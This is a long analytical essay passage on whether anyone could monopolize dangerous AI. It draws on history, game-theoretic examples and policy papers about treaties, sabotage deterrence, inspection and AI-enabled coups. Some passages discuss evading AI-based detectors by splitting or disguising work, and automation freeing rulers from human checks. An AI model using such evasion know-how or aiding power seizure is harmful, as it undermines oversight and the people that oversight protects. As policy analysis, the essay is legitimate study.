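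People also did not forget how to make guns. When foreign warships began to threaten the coast in the 19th century, the domain of Saga learned to cast modern iron cannon from a translated Dutch manual, after several failures. By then Japanese guns were far behind Western ones. The shogunate could keep using old designs because no foreign power had challenged it for two centuries. A government that froze AI development today would have foreign rivals from the start, as well as businesses at home that want better models every year. The Japanese case is therefore evidence that controls can hold for a long time when demand is low, but anyone trying to monopolize AI would face high demand.

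### The same discovery ten days apart

In AI the time to rebuild may be very short, because several teams are often close to the same discovery. The clearest example so far is from October 2026 and concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a long list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. Each condition has three parts, at least one of which must hold. With n variables there are 2^n assignments to try. Computer scientists had relied since 1999 on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that every method needs exponentially many steps in the worst case, at least about 2^(cn) for some fixed number c above zero.

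The exponential time hypothesis is false. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), one of the company's internal models found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT on October 16, with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. Anthropic published after that and described the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. Two outside researchers had posted simpler proofs by October 28, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If a government had closed either company on October 15, the other would still have had the result before the end of the month.

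The result is harmless. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method is no better than trying every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 statements and conditions, far more than any computer can hold. A proof also needs no laboratory or large training run once a capable model exists, so the case is better evidence about ideas than about building a new model.

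It happened again four weeks later, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP≠VNP, an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem, about four hours apart, as the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) thought the techniques looked similar, while 张 noted differences at some key steps. The discoveries were probably further apart than four hours, since a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it as soon as a competitor does. But near-simultaneous discovery is not surprising when two companies have models of similar ability, trained on much the same literature, and apply them to the same well-known problems.

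A discovery can also spread as a rumor. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company started on September 1, after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of these problems, and used roughly 10,000 AI agents. OpenAI had the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started, according to a passage from the company that Willison quotes.

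It is disputed how independent this was. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related research with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. Scientific American reported his allegation that rumors of their method, not only of their success, had reached OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the two approaches appear to be different. If Buckmaster is right, this is partly a case of leakage. Either version is a problem for a monopolist, because news that something is possible can be enough to start a search, as the Bell Telephone report was for Ellis. The French government committed to a nuclear program in 1954, after Britain's successful test had undermined the belief that only a superpower could manage one.

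### What closing most of the teams achieves

An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose 20 teams are working independently toward a dangerous capability, and each has a 10% chance of reaching it in any given year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Now suppose the government closes 15 of them. For the five that remain, the chance is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

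The government has shut down three quarters of the teams and cut the yearly chance that at least one succeeds by about half. The average wait for a first success rises from a little over one year to about two and a half. The five remaining teams have a 93% chance of at least one success within five years. To keep that chance below 10% over a decade, the government would have to cut each team's yearly chance of success from 10% to about 0.2%.

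As training costs fall, more groups can afford to try, which raises the chance that one succeeds. If the five teams became ten in the second year and 20 in the third, the chance of at least one success over the three years would be about 97%, compared with 79% if there were still only five.

Real teams are neither equal nor independent. If five rich laboratories account for nearly all of the chance, a government that closes those five gains far more than the example suggests. It also gains more if the small teams mostly depend on ideas that the large ones publish. But if all 20 are waiting for the same missing idea, closing 15 changes little, because the remaining teams will use the idea when it appears. The events of October and November 2026 look more like this case, at least for mathematics. A monopolist who wants more than a delay would have to suppress the ideas as well as close the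 teams.

### What prevention would demand

The obvious way to stop ideas from spreading is to restrict publication. American law does this in an extreme form for nuclear weapons, treating information about their design as secret from the moment it comes into being, even if a private citizen thinks of it at home. In 1979 the US Department of Energy sued to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article that guessed at how the hydrogen bomb works. The department eventually lost. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the lawsuit drew attention to the article, in effect confirmed some of its guesses, and made collecting such information a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed report on bomb development, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos.

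Bomb design is a narrow subject, whereas most AI researchers work on making models cheaper and more capable. A method that lowers the cost of a model for reading X-rays may lower the cost of a dangerous one just as much, and a censor would have to judge every such method before anyone knew what it would lead to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence, would still restrict research as well as chips. The best reason is that a limit on the size of training runs prevents less each year as methods improve, and slower research would keep the limit effective for longer.

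A ban on publication does not stop anyone from making the same discovery in private. To prevent that, a government would have to monitor the research itself, some of which would be too small to stand out. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) OpenAI's agents produced in September would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, or $50 per million tokens. Anthropic's model found the core of its 3-SAT method with 14 million tokens, which would cost about $700 at the same price. The real cost was probably higher, since Anthropic had to train the model and may have paid for failed attempts. But an inspector looking for large electricity bills would not notice a job of this size. He would have to know what people in universities, companies and eventually homes were asking their AI agents to work on.

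The monopolist would also have to keep up this surveillance for as long as people owned computers, and tighten it as costs fell. If the monopolist stopped for two years, several groups might acquire the AI it had spent decades denying them.

### Costly experiments and practical skill

A defender of premise 4 can object that the comparison with mathematics is misleading, because building a frontier model takes far more than a good idea. Many methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, and only a few organizations can afford to test them at that scale. Their engineers also know much that they never write down, such as which warning signs in a training run matter. If so, a government that controls the largest data centers and employs the best engineers controls most of the discoveries, and everyone else will progress as slowly as the bomb programs did.

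This argument has considerable merit, and it is the main reason a monopolist could expect a delay of years for abilities at the very frontier, whereas reinventing a cipher took only thought. But the first team to run an experiment often spares later teams from having to repeat it. Soviet scientists still had to run experiments on their own design, but the American reports and Fuchs's documents gave them the confidence to pursue fewer designs at once. Similarly, a rival in AI who learns which of ten approaches worked can skip the other nine.

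Practical skill is also easier to transfer in software. The skill of casting explosives could not be sent by mail, but a program that trains a model contains thousands of small decisions that its developers learned through experience, and anyone with a copy and suitable machines can run it. Staff who leave a laboratory take the rest of the knowledge with them. An engineer whose AI company has been shut down needs only a new employer with enough chips, whereas a lord's soldiers, once dismissed by a king, needed a new paymaster with land and money.

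AI can supply some of the skill needed to build more AI. In November 2026, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that OpenAI's 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Help that once depended on having the right colleague was available to them for the price of a subscription or some computing time. If any open-weight models already in circulation are good enough to help design and debug their own successors, failing to remove them also makes it harder to stop people from building new ones.

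### AI as an enforcer

The monopolist would have the best AI and could use it to look for attempts to reinvent the technology. Human inspectors are too few to read every research paper or examine every large computing job, but AI agents could do both. They might also recognize a forbidden project from small signs, such as an unusual order for chips or a group of specialists who suddenly stop publishing.

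How well this works depends on how much a forbidden project has to do. Suppose it takes ten large training runs, and the detector has only a 30% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that it misses all ten is

0.7^10 ≈ 3%

Now suppose better methods have reduced the whole project to one short run, and the detector has improved enough to catch 99% of them. If people attempt ten such projects a year, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10% in the first year and 63% over a decade. Even an excellent detector is therefore not good enough against many small projects, though a mediocre one is good enough against large ones. The people running the small projects would also have AI, which they could use to split up or disguise their work.

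Such a detector would also flag many innocent people. If it examined ten million computing jobs a year and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 10,000 false alarms to find ten real projects. Other AI agents could sort through the alarms, but only with access to what all these people were doing, and that access would also let a state find out who is planning a strike or writing a hostile book.

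The monopolist could try to stay so far ahead that whatever others reinvent is already obsolete, instead of trying to catch everyone. This strategy relies on preponderance again, which does little against a pathogen that spreads faster than a vaccine. A lead is also hard to use, because showing what the AI can do reveals which goals are achievable, and keeping discoveries secret, as GCHQ did, may not stop others from making them.

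Detection is the more promising use, and a state could do it extensively at home, where it can require cloud companies to admit its AI agents to their data centers and punish those that refuse. Abroad, it would have to ask other governments to let its AI examine their most important research, and a government that suspected it of seeking lasting supremacy would have strong reason to refuse.

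## Disarmament among states that have no overlord

A king could punish a duke as a rebel for keeping royal officers out of his castle, but a government has the right to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centers. Premise 5 of the disarmament model is that someone can subdue all rivals without unbearable losses. In AI, the rivals hardest to subdue are states, and the two leaders, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

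### What a king held over his lords

A medieval king was the overlord of his great vassals, and that status could help him act against them. In 1202, Philip II of France summoned King John of England to answer a complaint before the French royal court. John was a sovereign in England, but he held Normandy and other French lands as Philip's vassal, and when he didn't appear, the court declared those lands forfeit. Philip still had to take Normandy by force, which he had done by 1204, but the judgment gave other lords a respectable reason to join him or stay out of his way.

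Kings could also make submission attractive. Henry IV ended the French wars of religion partly by giving large payments, pensions and provincial governorships to leaders of the Catholic League, who had fought him for years. A noble who gave up his garrison lost his independence, but he seldom lost his life and usually kept his estates and rank. He could also hope for a command in the royal army. If a neighbor then seized his fields, he could sue in the king's courts instead of calling out his own men.

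No state is overlord of all the others. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including China and the United States, can veto enforcement against itself. A superpower among its allies comes closest to being an overlord. Japan and Germany rely on American protection and have not built nuclear weapons, although both probably could. The United States might persuade them to accept American control of the most dangerous AI on similar terms. It lacks this leverage over China, which does not depend on it for protection.

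### Why title alone did not decide

A defender of the model can draw a good reply from Elias, which is that the monopoly mechanism eventually produces an overlord with real power, and states lack one only because their contest is unfinished. The early kings of France controlled little beyond the region around Paris, and some of their vassals were stronger than they were. John's father had ruled more of France than the French king did. The rival houses fought for centuries, and if a different one had won, it would probably have taken the crown as well, as the English kings tried to do in the Hundred Years' War. According to E-International Relations' *Norbert Elias, Process Sociology and International Relations*, Elias expected the contests that had eliminated feudal lords to continue among states, perhaps until a world state controlled the instruments of violence.

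So the lack of an overlord is not enough to refute premise 5. The objection also has to rest on how destructive the fighting would be. Philip got Normandy largely intact, and its revenues helped pay for his later wars. Elias's mechanism depends on victories like this, because each one has to leave the winner stronger for the next. A nuclear war would probably destroy many of the winner's cities, if there was a winner at all.

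### Hobbes's gladiators

Hobbes saw that his argument for a common power seemed to apply to kings as well as to their subjects. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he wrote that sovereigns are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighboring countries. Yet he did not propose a sovereign over the sovereigns. He thought their standoff does not produce the misery of individuals who live without a government, because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects".

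Even on Hobbes's own terms, the case for a Leviathan was weaker among states than among individuals. A man with no government has to guard his field himself, which leaves him little time to work it, and somebody may still kill him in his sleep. A state can protect its frontier with a fort while thousands of people behind it farm and trade. States are also less fragile than people. Hobbes began from the fact that the weakest person can kill the strongest, but the weakest kingdoms of his day usually could not destroy the strongest.

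Nuclear missiles undermine this reasoning, because they fly over the frontier and hit the people whose industry the forts protected. An offense-dominant AI could similarly hit power grids and hospitals, at a price that small states could afford. If states become as vulnerable as individuals, they have the same reason to want a common power, but they would still struggle to create one. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", and a state that disarms first has nobody to protect it if another breaks the agreement. Two nuclear powers could hand their weapons to a world sovereign only if they trusted it, and each other, throughout the handover.

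### Whether mutual fear can replace a monopoly

Nuclear powers have no sovereign above them, yet they have so far avoided attacking one another's homelands on anything like the scale of the World Wars. Van Benthem van der Bergh (2012), in *Norbert Elias and the human condition*, recalls a friendly quarrel with Elias in the 1980s over whether this could last.

Elias thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were in a "double bind". Neither could appeal to a superior force, so whatever one did for its own safety alarmed the other. He also believed that great powers are prone to what he called hegemonic fever, an intoxication with the struggle for supremacy, and that nuclear weapons had not ended it. He saw the Cold War as the last in a long series of elimination contests and told a friend that there was a 50% chance of nuclear war. He expected that even if one side won and ruled the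 world, revolts would eventually break up its rule. Anyone who cites Elias in support of a worldwide monopoly of AI needs to address that prediction.

Van Benthem van der Bergh thought nuclear weapons had restrained the great powers, and wrote of the unintended rise of a "nuclear Leviathan". Once each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither could hope for a victory worth having. His main evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy chose a blockade over bombing or invading Cuba, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew his missiles in return for a promise not to invade and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Afterward both governments tried to avoid another such crisis. The Americans limited their bombing of North Vietnam, the Soviets supported the North but kept their ground combat forces out of the war, and the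 two sides set up a hotline and negotiated a series of arms treaties.

The Cold War's end without a nuclear war is weaker evidence against Elias than it seems, because his estimate also allowed a 50% chance of peace. If the rival theory implied a 95% chance, the peaceful outcome favors it by 95 to 50, or about two to one, so someone who began by thinking Elias twice as likely to be right should now be undecided. Van Benthem van der Bergh himself accepted that people who spoke of lucky escapes in 1962 were not exaggerating. Kennedy put the danger at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

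Deterrence also did less than a king did, because it discouraged two governments from using their weapons on each other without disarming either. It might therefore keep the peace between great powers in place of a monopolist, but do nothing about private groups that are willing to risk everything.

Deterrence also works only as long as each side is sure it could strike back. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might still be quick to fire in a crisis.

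### The years when one state had the bomb

The closest precedent for a monopoly of dangerous AI is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government did not make that threat. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply. Van Benthem van der Bergh notes that even later, when the American arsenal was large and far superior, the United States did not actively use its advantage. The American monopoly did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

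In June 1946 the United States offered to replace its atomic monopoly with an international one. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would dispose of its bombs once the system was working.

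The Soviet government wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of all bombs first and detailed controls later. Each side asked the other to take the greater risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and stop their own program while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the Americans to destroy their bombs before they could check what the Soviets were doing. Under either plan, the Americans would still have known how to build bombs. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

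The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had a more limited aim and was more successful. It recognizes five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and bars all other members from having nuclear weapons. In return, the others are entitled to share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Van Benthem van der Bergh writes that the United States and the Soviet Union initiated the treaty together because neither wanted its allies to drag it into a nuclear war. Nearly every country joined. Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. The treaty has limited the number of nuclear states remarkably well, but it protects an oligopoly, and none of the five recognized powers has given up its weapons under it.

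It would be harder to persuade states to accept an unequal bargain over AI than over nuclear weapons. A country can run nuclear power stations without having bombs, while inspectors track the fuel. But an AI model that designs drugs may be the same one that could design a pathogen, so a government that gave up the dangerous capability would also give up much of the useful one. *the perpetual technological cage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that non-proliferation limited only the means of destruction, whereas a monopoly of superintelligence would limit "the means of invention itself".

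The post also cites Ukraine, which agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and received security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia has since invaded it twice. A French noble who had surrendered his fortress could at least ask the king's judges to protect his land. Any government that the great powers ask to surrender its best AI will want to know who would protect the country afterwards.

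### When a weaker rival prefers war

A state that is falling behind may decide to fight while it still has a chance. Let p be its chance of winning a war now, c the cost of that war to it, and s the share it expects to end up with if it waits, all measured as percentages of what is at stake. If the winner takes everything, the state does better by fighting when

p − c > s

Suppose the weaker state has a 40% chance of winning a war now, and expects to have to settle for 10% of what is in dispute once its rival's AI is ready. If its losses from war would equal 15% of what is in dispute, fighting is worth 40 − 15 = 25%, which is better than 10%, so it attacks. If its losses would equal 60%, fighting is worth 40 − 60 = −20%, so it accepts the 10%. The state attacks if it expects losses below 30% and settles if it expects losses above that.

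Even the less destructive war is wasteful. If the stronger state also loses 15%, it can expect 60 − 15 = 45%, so the two states together get 70% and destroy the rest. Both would do better with any settlement that gave the weaker state between 25% and 55%. But if the stronger state promises 35%, nobody can make it hand over more than 10% once its AI is ready, and the weaker state knows this in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 analysis of how such a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know all the facts. A king who dealt with many lords over many years could more easily get them to believe his promises, because a lord could see whether those who had already submitted still had their pensions.

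The prospect of heavy losses also restrains the would-be monopolist. Suppose the stronger state holds 60% of what is at stake and the weaker holds 40%. If the stronger state attacks to disarm the weaker one, with a 60% chance of victory and losses equal to 60% of the stakes, it can expect 60 − 60 = 0. Even with a 95% chance of victory, it can expect only 35%, much less than it already has. To gain from attacking, it would need a victory that was both nearly certain and low in losses. Against a nuclear power, it would first have to make retaliation ineffective, and a rival that saw this coming would have its strongest reason to attack.

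War losses of 60% do not guarantee peace. A government that expects to lose its country and perhaps its life, rather than keep a small share, may value that future at −50% and so prefer a war worth −20%. It may also find an option that would bring it smaller losses than war. For example, it would lose very little by launching a cyberattack on a data center if the other side did not retaliate.

### A winner that promises restraint

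Of the positions on interstate rivalry over AI, the dominance doctrine described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to Elias's account of the victorious king. Its proponents expect recursive self-improvement to turn even a small lead into one that nobody can close. The winner could then stop every other AI program by threat or by force. The paper describes this view without endorsing it. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept a non-proliferation regime, and in return the United States would leave it alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

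This offer resembles a king's pension to disarmed rivals, but the United States would be making it before it had a king's power. By the calculation above, it would come when China had the most to gain from attacking at once and the least reason to believe American promises. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then either intimidate it or disarm it with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States.

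*Demonstrating Restraint* looks for ways to make the promise believable. Patell and Guest want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to "trample" its adversaries, by which they mean threatening their survival. They do not ask it to give up such AI. The United States could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow, or build hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities. They also discuss escrow arrangements but regard these as speculative.

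Patell and Guest name two difficulties. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might be trivial to a United States with overwhelming power. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and the same leaders may want more once they can have it. Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was convinced that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use it.

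Their best argument is that a rival is unlikely to be so sure. It may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to trample others. Take the weaker state from the example, which has 40% now, fears a drop to 10% and could get 25% from a cheap war. It gains by attacking only if it thinks the drop is more likely than not. If it puts the chance of each of the three conditions at 80%, given the ones before, the chance of all three is

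0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

and it attacks. If it puts each at 70%, the chance is about 34% and it waits. A promise that is only partly credible could therefore prevent a war, though a few alarming speeches could undo the effect.

A promise to share power is most valuable before anyone knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of having all of it, and so could agree in advance that the winner will share. But it notes that the winner would have no incentive to share afterward. The agreement would need an enforcement mechanism that works even against a superintelligent opponent, and nobody has yet shown how to build such a mechanism.

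### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats instead of promises. It expects states to deter any bid for supremacy by threatening sabotage, ranging from covert interference in training runs to physical attacks on data centers. If the threat works, no state tries for a monopoly. The result would be a balance among several states with AI, each able to block the others' most ambitious projects and none in charge.

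The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power can wait until someone attacks it and then retaliate, but a saboteur has to act before the dangerous AI exists, based on a guess about how close it is. The saboteur also has to find the project. This is feasible while training a frontier model requires a huge data center, but gets harder as training costs fall.

Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's AI research. They also find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. If they are right, the threat is least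 believable early on, when sabotage would be easiest, and most believable later, when there may be little time left to carry it out.

### Agreements in place of a monopolist

The remaining proposals replace the monopolist with an agreement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues for one using the same assumptions as people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that other governments know this. If so, those governments have good reason to attack the American project before it is finished.

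Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons rivals might not use force to stop the project. They might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or the rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race is too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Better security does not help much, because preventing rivals from keeping up by stealing the results gives them more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman also mention a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly ended up in military conflict, though players in a game risk nothing by starting a war.

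They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Holding back is better if

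10q > 1 + q

that is, if q is above one ninth, or about 11%. On these numbers very little trust is enough.

The result depends almost entirely on the value of winning alone, which is set at 2. It is low because Katzke and Futerman think a lone racer would probably provoke a war, lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy to whoever controlled the AI. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. So people who agree about the logic can still disagree about the policy, because they disagree about whether a state could control a superintelligence.

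Their remedy is a system of inspection, which they think could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. This is the weakest part of their case. The leading companies train their most capable models partly to sell them to ordinary customers, and they train them in the same data centers that serve everyone else.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes what such a system might look like. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computation in a training run, track AI chips, monitor their use, and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. Existing, safe applications would remain available. The paper warns that progress in AI could make the scheme less effective the longer governments wait.

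Yudkowsky, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argues for a treaty of this kind, backed by force. He would gather the specialized chips in a limited number of data centers under international supervision. If North Korea stole chips and built a secret data center, he says, the great powers should tell it to shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy the site with conventional weapons, even though North Korea has around 50 nuclear bombs. He wants them to announce this policy in advance so that everyone can foresee the punishment and avoid it. He rejects the objection that only a world tyranny could enforce such a ban, replying that people made the same prediction about nuclear weapons, and that non-proliferation slowed their spread for decades without a world tyranny.

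North Korea is an awkward example, since it built nuclear weapons in defiance of the non-proliferation system and nobody bombed it. Yudkowsky would answer that leaders must come to fear superintelligence more than they fear a war with North Korea. *The Closing Window* (2026) thinks this plausible, because leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also enforce the rule on others. But the United States and China could threaten a small state far more easily than they could threaten each other. If one of them cheated, the other would face the same choice as the weaker state in the preventive-war example. Their compliance would depend mainly on a shared belief that whoever builds a superintelligence will lose control of it, and a leader who stopped believing this would be strongly tempted to cheat.

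The weaker side can supply the inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war unless American development slows down, and the two governments agree that China will monitor it. China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains. China is the weaker party, unlike the kings whose officers inspected their vassals' castles, but it gains the right to inspect because it can still make a war unbearable.

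*The Closing Window* warns that an agreement built around the United States and China may not stay possible. If advanced AI development spreads to countries allied with neither, more governments will have to consent. A long conflict between the two powers could also end the diplomacy that any agreement depends on.

Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make limits on computing power ineffective, and they think an international AI monopoly modeled on Baruch's plan would meet some of the same obstacles. They are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which could succeed even if everything else failed, because whoever built a superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it. They also dispute that China is racing, and fear that American talk of a race could start one. Cooperation on safety requires much less of the American and Chinese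 governments than a ban does, but it leaves both free to keep building.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) comes closest to proposing a joint monopoly. They reject disarmament because giving up frontier AI would mean losing its medical and economic benefits, whereas giving up missiles frees money for better uses. Because models are non-rival, the leader can instead let the other side catch up at once by giving it a copy. Each government would suspect the other of hiding a better model, so Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries merge leading laboratories into one that is the best in the world. It would make an American and a Chinese version of each model, and the two countries would split the computing power for running them about equally.

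This arrangement addresses the motive for preventive war, because neither side expects to fall behind. It would also survive a quarrel better than Baruch's plan would have, since each government would already have a copy of the latest model if the other walked out. Dividing computing power would be harder. If the United States had six times as much as China, it would have to hand over about two fifths of it to make them equal. Either side would also still be tempted to run a secret laboratory if it thought it could outdo the joint one.

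As Goldstein and Salib describe it, the laboratory would still have competitors, so it would not be a monopoly. To make it one, the two governments would have to close every other frontier developer, first at home and then abroad. *the perpetual technological cage* predicts that they would offer other countries some money and technology in exchange for cooperation, then use force if necessary. Such pressure might work on a country that depends on either government for its defense. But India, France and Russia have their own nuclear weapons, and trying to disarm any of them would risk the same wartime losses that protect the United States and China from each other.

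## Rule without soldiers and officials

Premise 6 of the disarmament model is that the monopolist still depends on many people, as the kings did, and that this dependence restrains it. A monopoly of dangerous AI becomes harder to establish if any of the first five premises fails, but it may be easier to hold if premise 6 fails. Its subjects would then lose what made the state's monopoly of force answerable to them.

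### Why soldiers and officials obey

Weber wrote that lasting rule requires control of an administrative staff and the equipment it uses. Staff obey partly because they believe the ruler has a right to command them, whether that belief rests on custom, law or the ruler's extraordinary personal gifts. They also obey for material reward and social honor, such as a civil servant's salary or a knight's rank. Weber thought the fear of losing these rewards was the "final and decisive basis" of the staff's solidarity with the ruler.

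A prince who took a lord's cannon owned it, but he had to keep paying the gunners, and they had to keep believing he was worth obeying. The expropriation Weber described therefore left the state owning all the weapons but still needing people to use them. An autonomous weapon does the gunner's job itself, so its owner can fire it without anyone else's consent.

### Refusal and bargaining

A ruler who depends on soldiers and officials has to consider that they may refuse orders. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his Attorney General to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The Attorney General and his deputy both refused and left office. A third official carried out the order, but the outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following August. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites this case, along with soldiers'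 frequent refusals to help with coups, as evidence that human reluctance has been a crucial check on power. Soldiers can also turn against the ruler. In Petrograd in 1917, men of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators, then mutinied the next morning and brought other regiments into the revolt. The tsar abdicated within days.

Rulers also had to bargain with the people who fought for them and paid taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more inclusive because they relied on their citizens for taxes, labor and military service. A government that wanted motivated soldiers and educated workers had reason to extend political rights and pay for schools. Elias had described much the same process.

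Neither restraint is reliable. Weber thought that a civil servant whose superiors insist on an order after he objects is honor-bound to carry it out conscientiously, even if it seems wrong to him. Without that discipline, he wrote, "the whole apparatus would fall to pieces." Many armies have obeyed terrible orders. In July 1942, the commander of a German reserve police battalion told his men to shoot Jews in the Polish town of Józefów, but offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward at first. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The government arrested him, and the troops went in under other officers. Bargaining can also be slow. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 but had no elected national parliament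 until 1906.

A human staff does not guarantee decent government, but it can restrain a ruler, because he cannot know in advance which order his soldiers will refuse and may lose his position if he guesses wrong. Much of this restraint probably consists of rulers not daring to give certain orders, which leaves few traces in the historical record.

### How AI could end the dependence

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a security apparatus, meaning the police, intelligence services and military, ties a government to its people in two ways. The government cannot do too much harm to the apparatus, or to the part of the population its members come from, because those members could overthrow it or stand by while others do. The members can also refuse particular orders, alone or as whole organizations. Automation weakens both ties, since machines have no relatives in the population and their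 owner can configure them to obey. AI might also help a government predict a protest and stop it before it grows.

Tax revenue could follow the same pattern. Governments funded by oil need less from their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to resemble these "rentier states". It would lose little by ignoring people who neither fight for it nor pay taxes. Norway is an important exception, since it has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Such institutions can last, at least for some decades, after a state comes to need less from its citizens.

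Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, is less hopeful. He argues that the owners of capital have always depended on skilled people and workers, and that capable AI and robots would end this. Military power would no longer depend on population size. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support people whom AI had put out of work. Carvalho notes that in 19th-century Japan, conscripted peasants with modern rifles made the samurai's skill with the sword obsolete. Rifles made rulers need more people, an effect that AI weapons would reverse. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. It depends on elites acting mostly from self-interest. Of the foundations of democratic institutions he lists, which include empathy and national identity, AI directly removes only mutual dependence.

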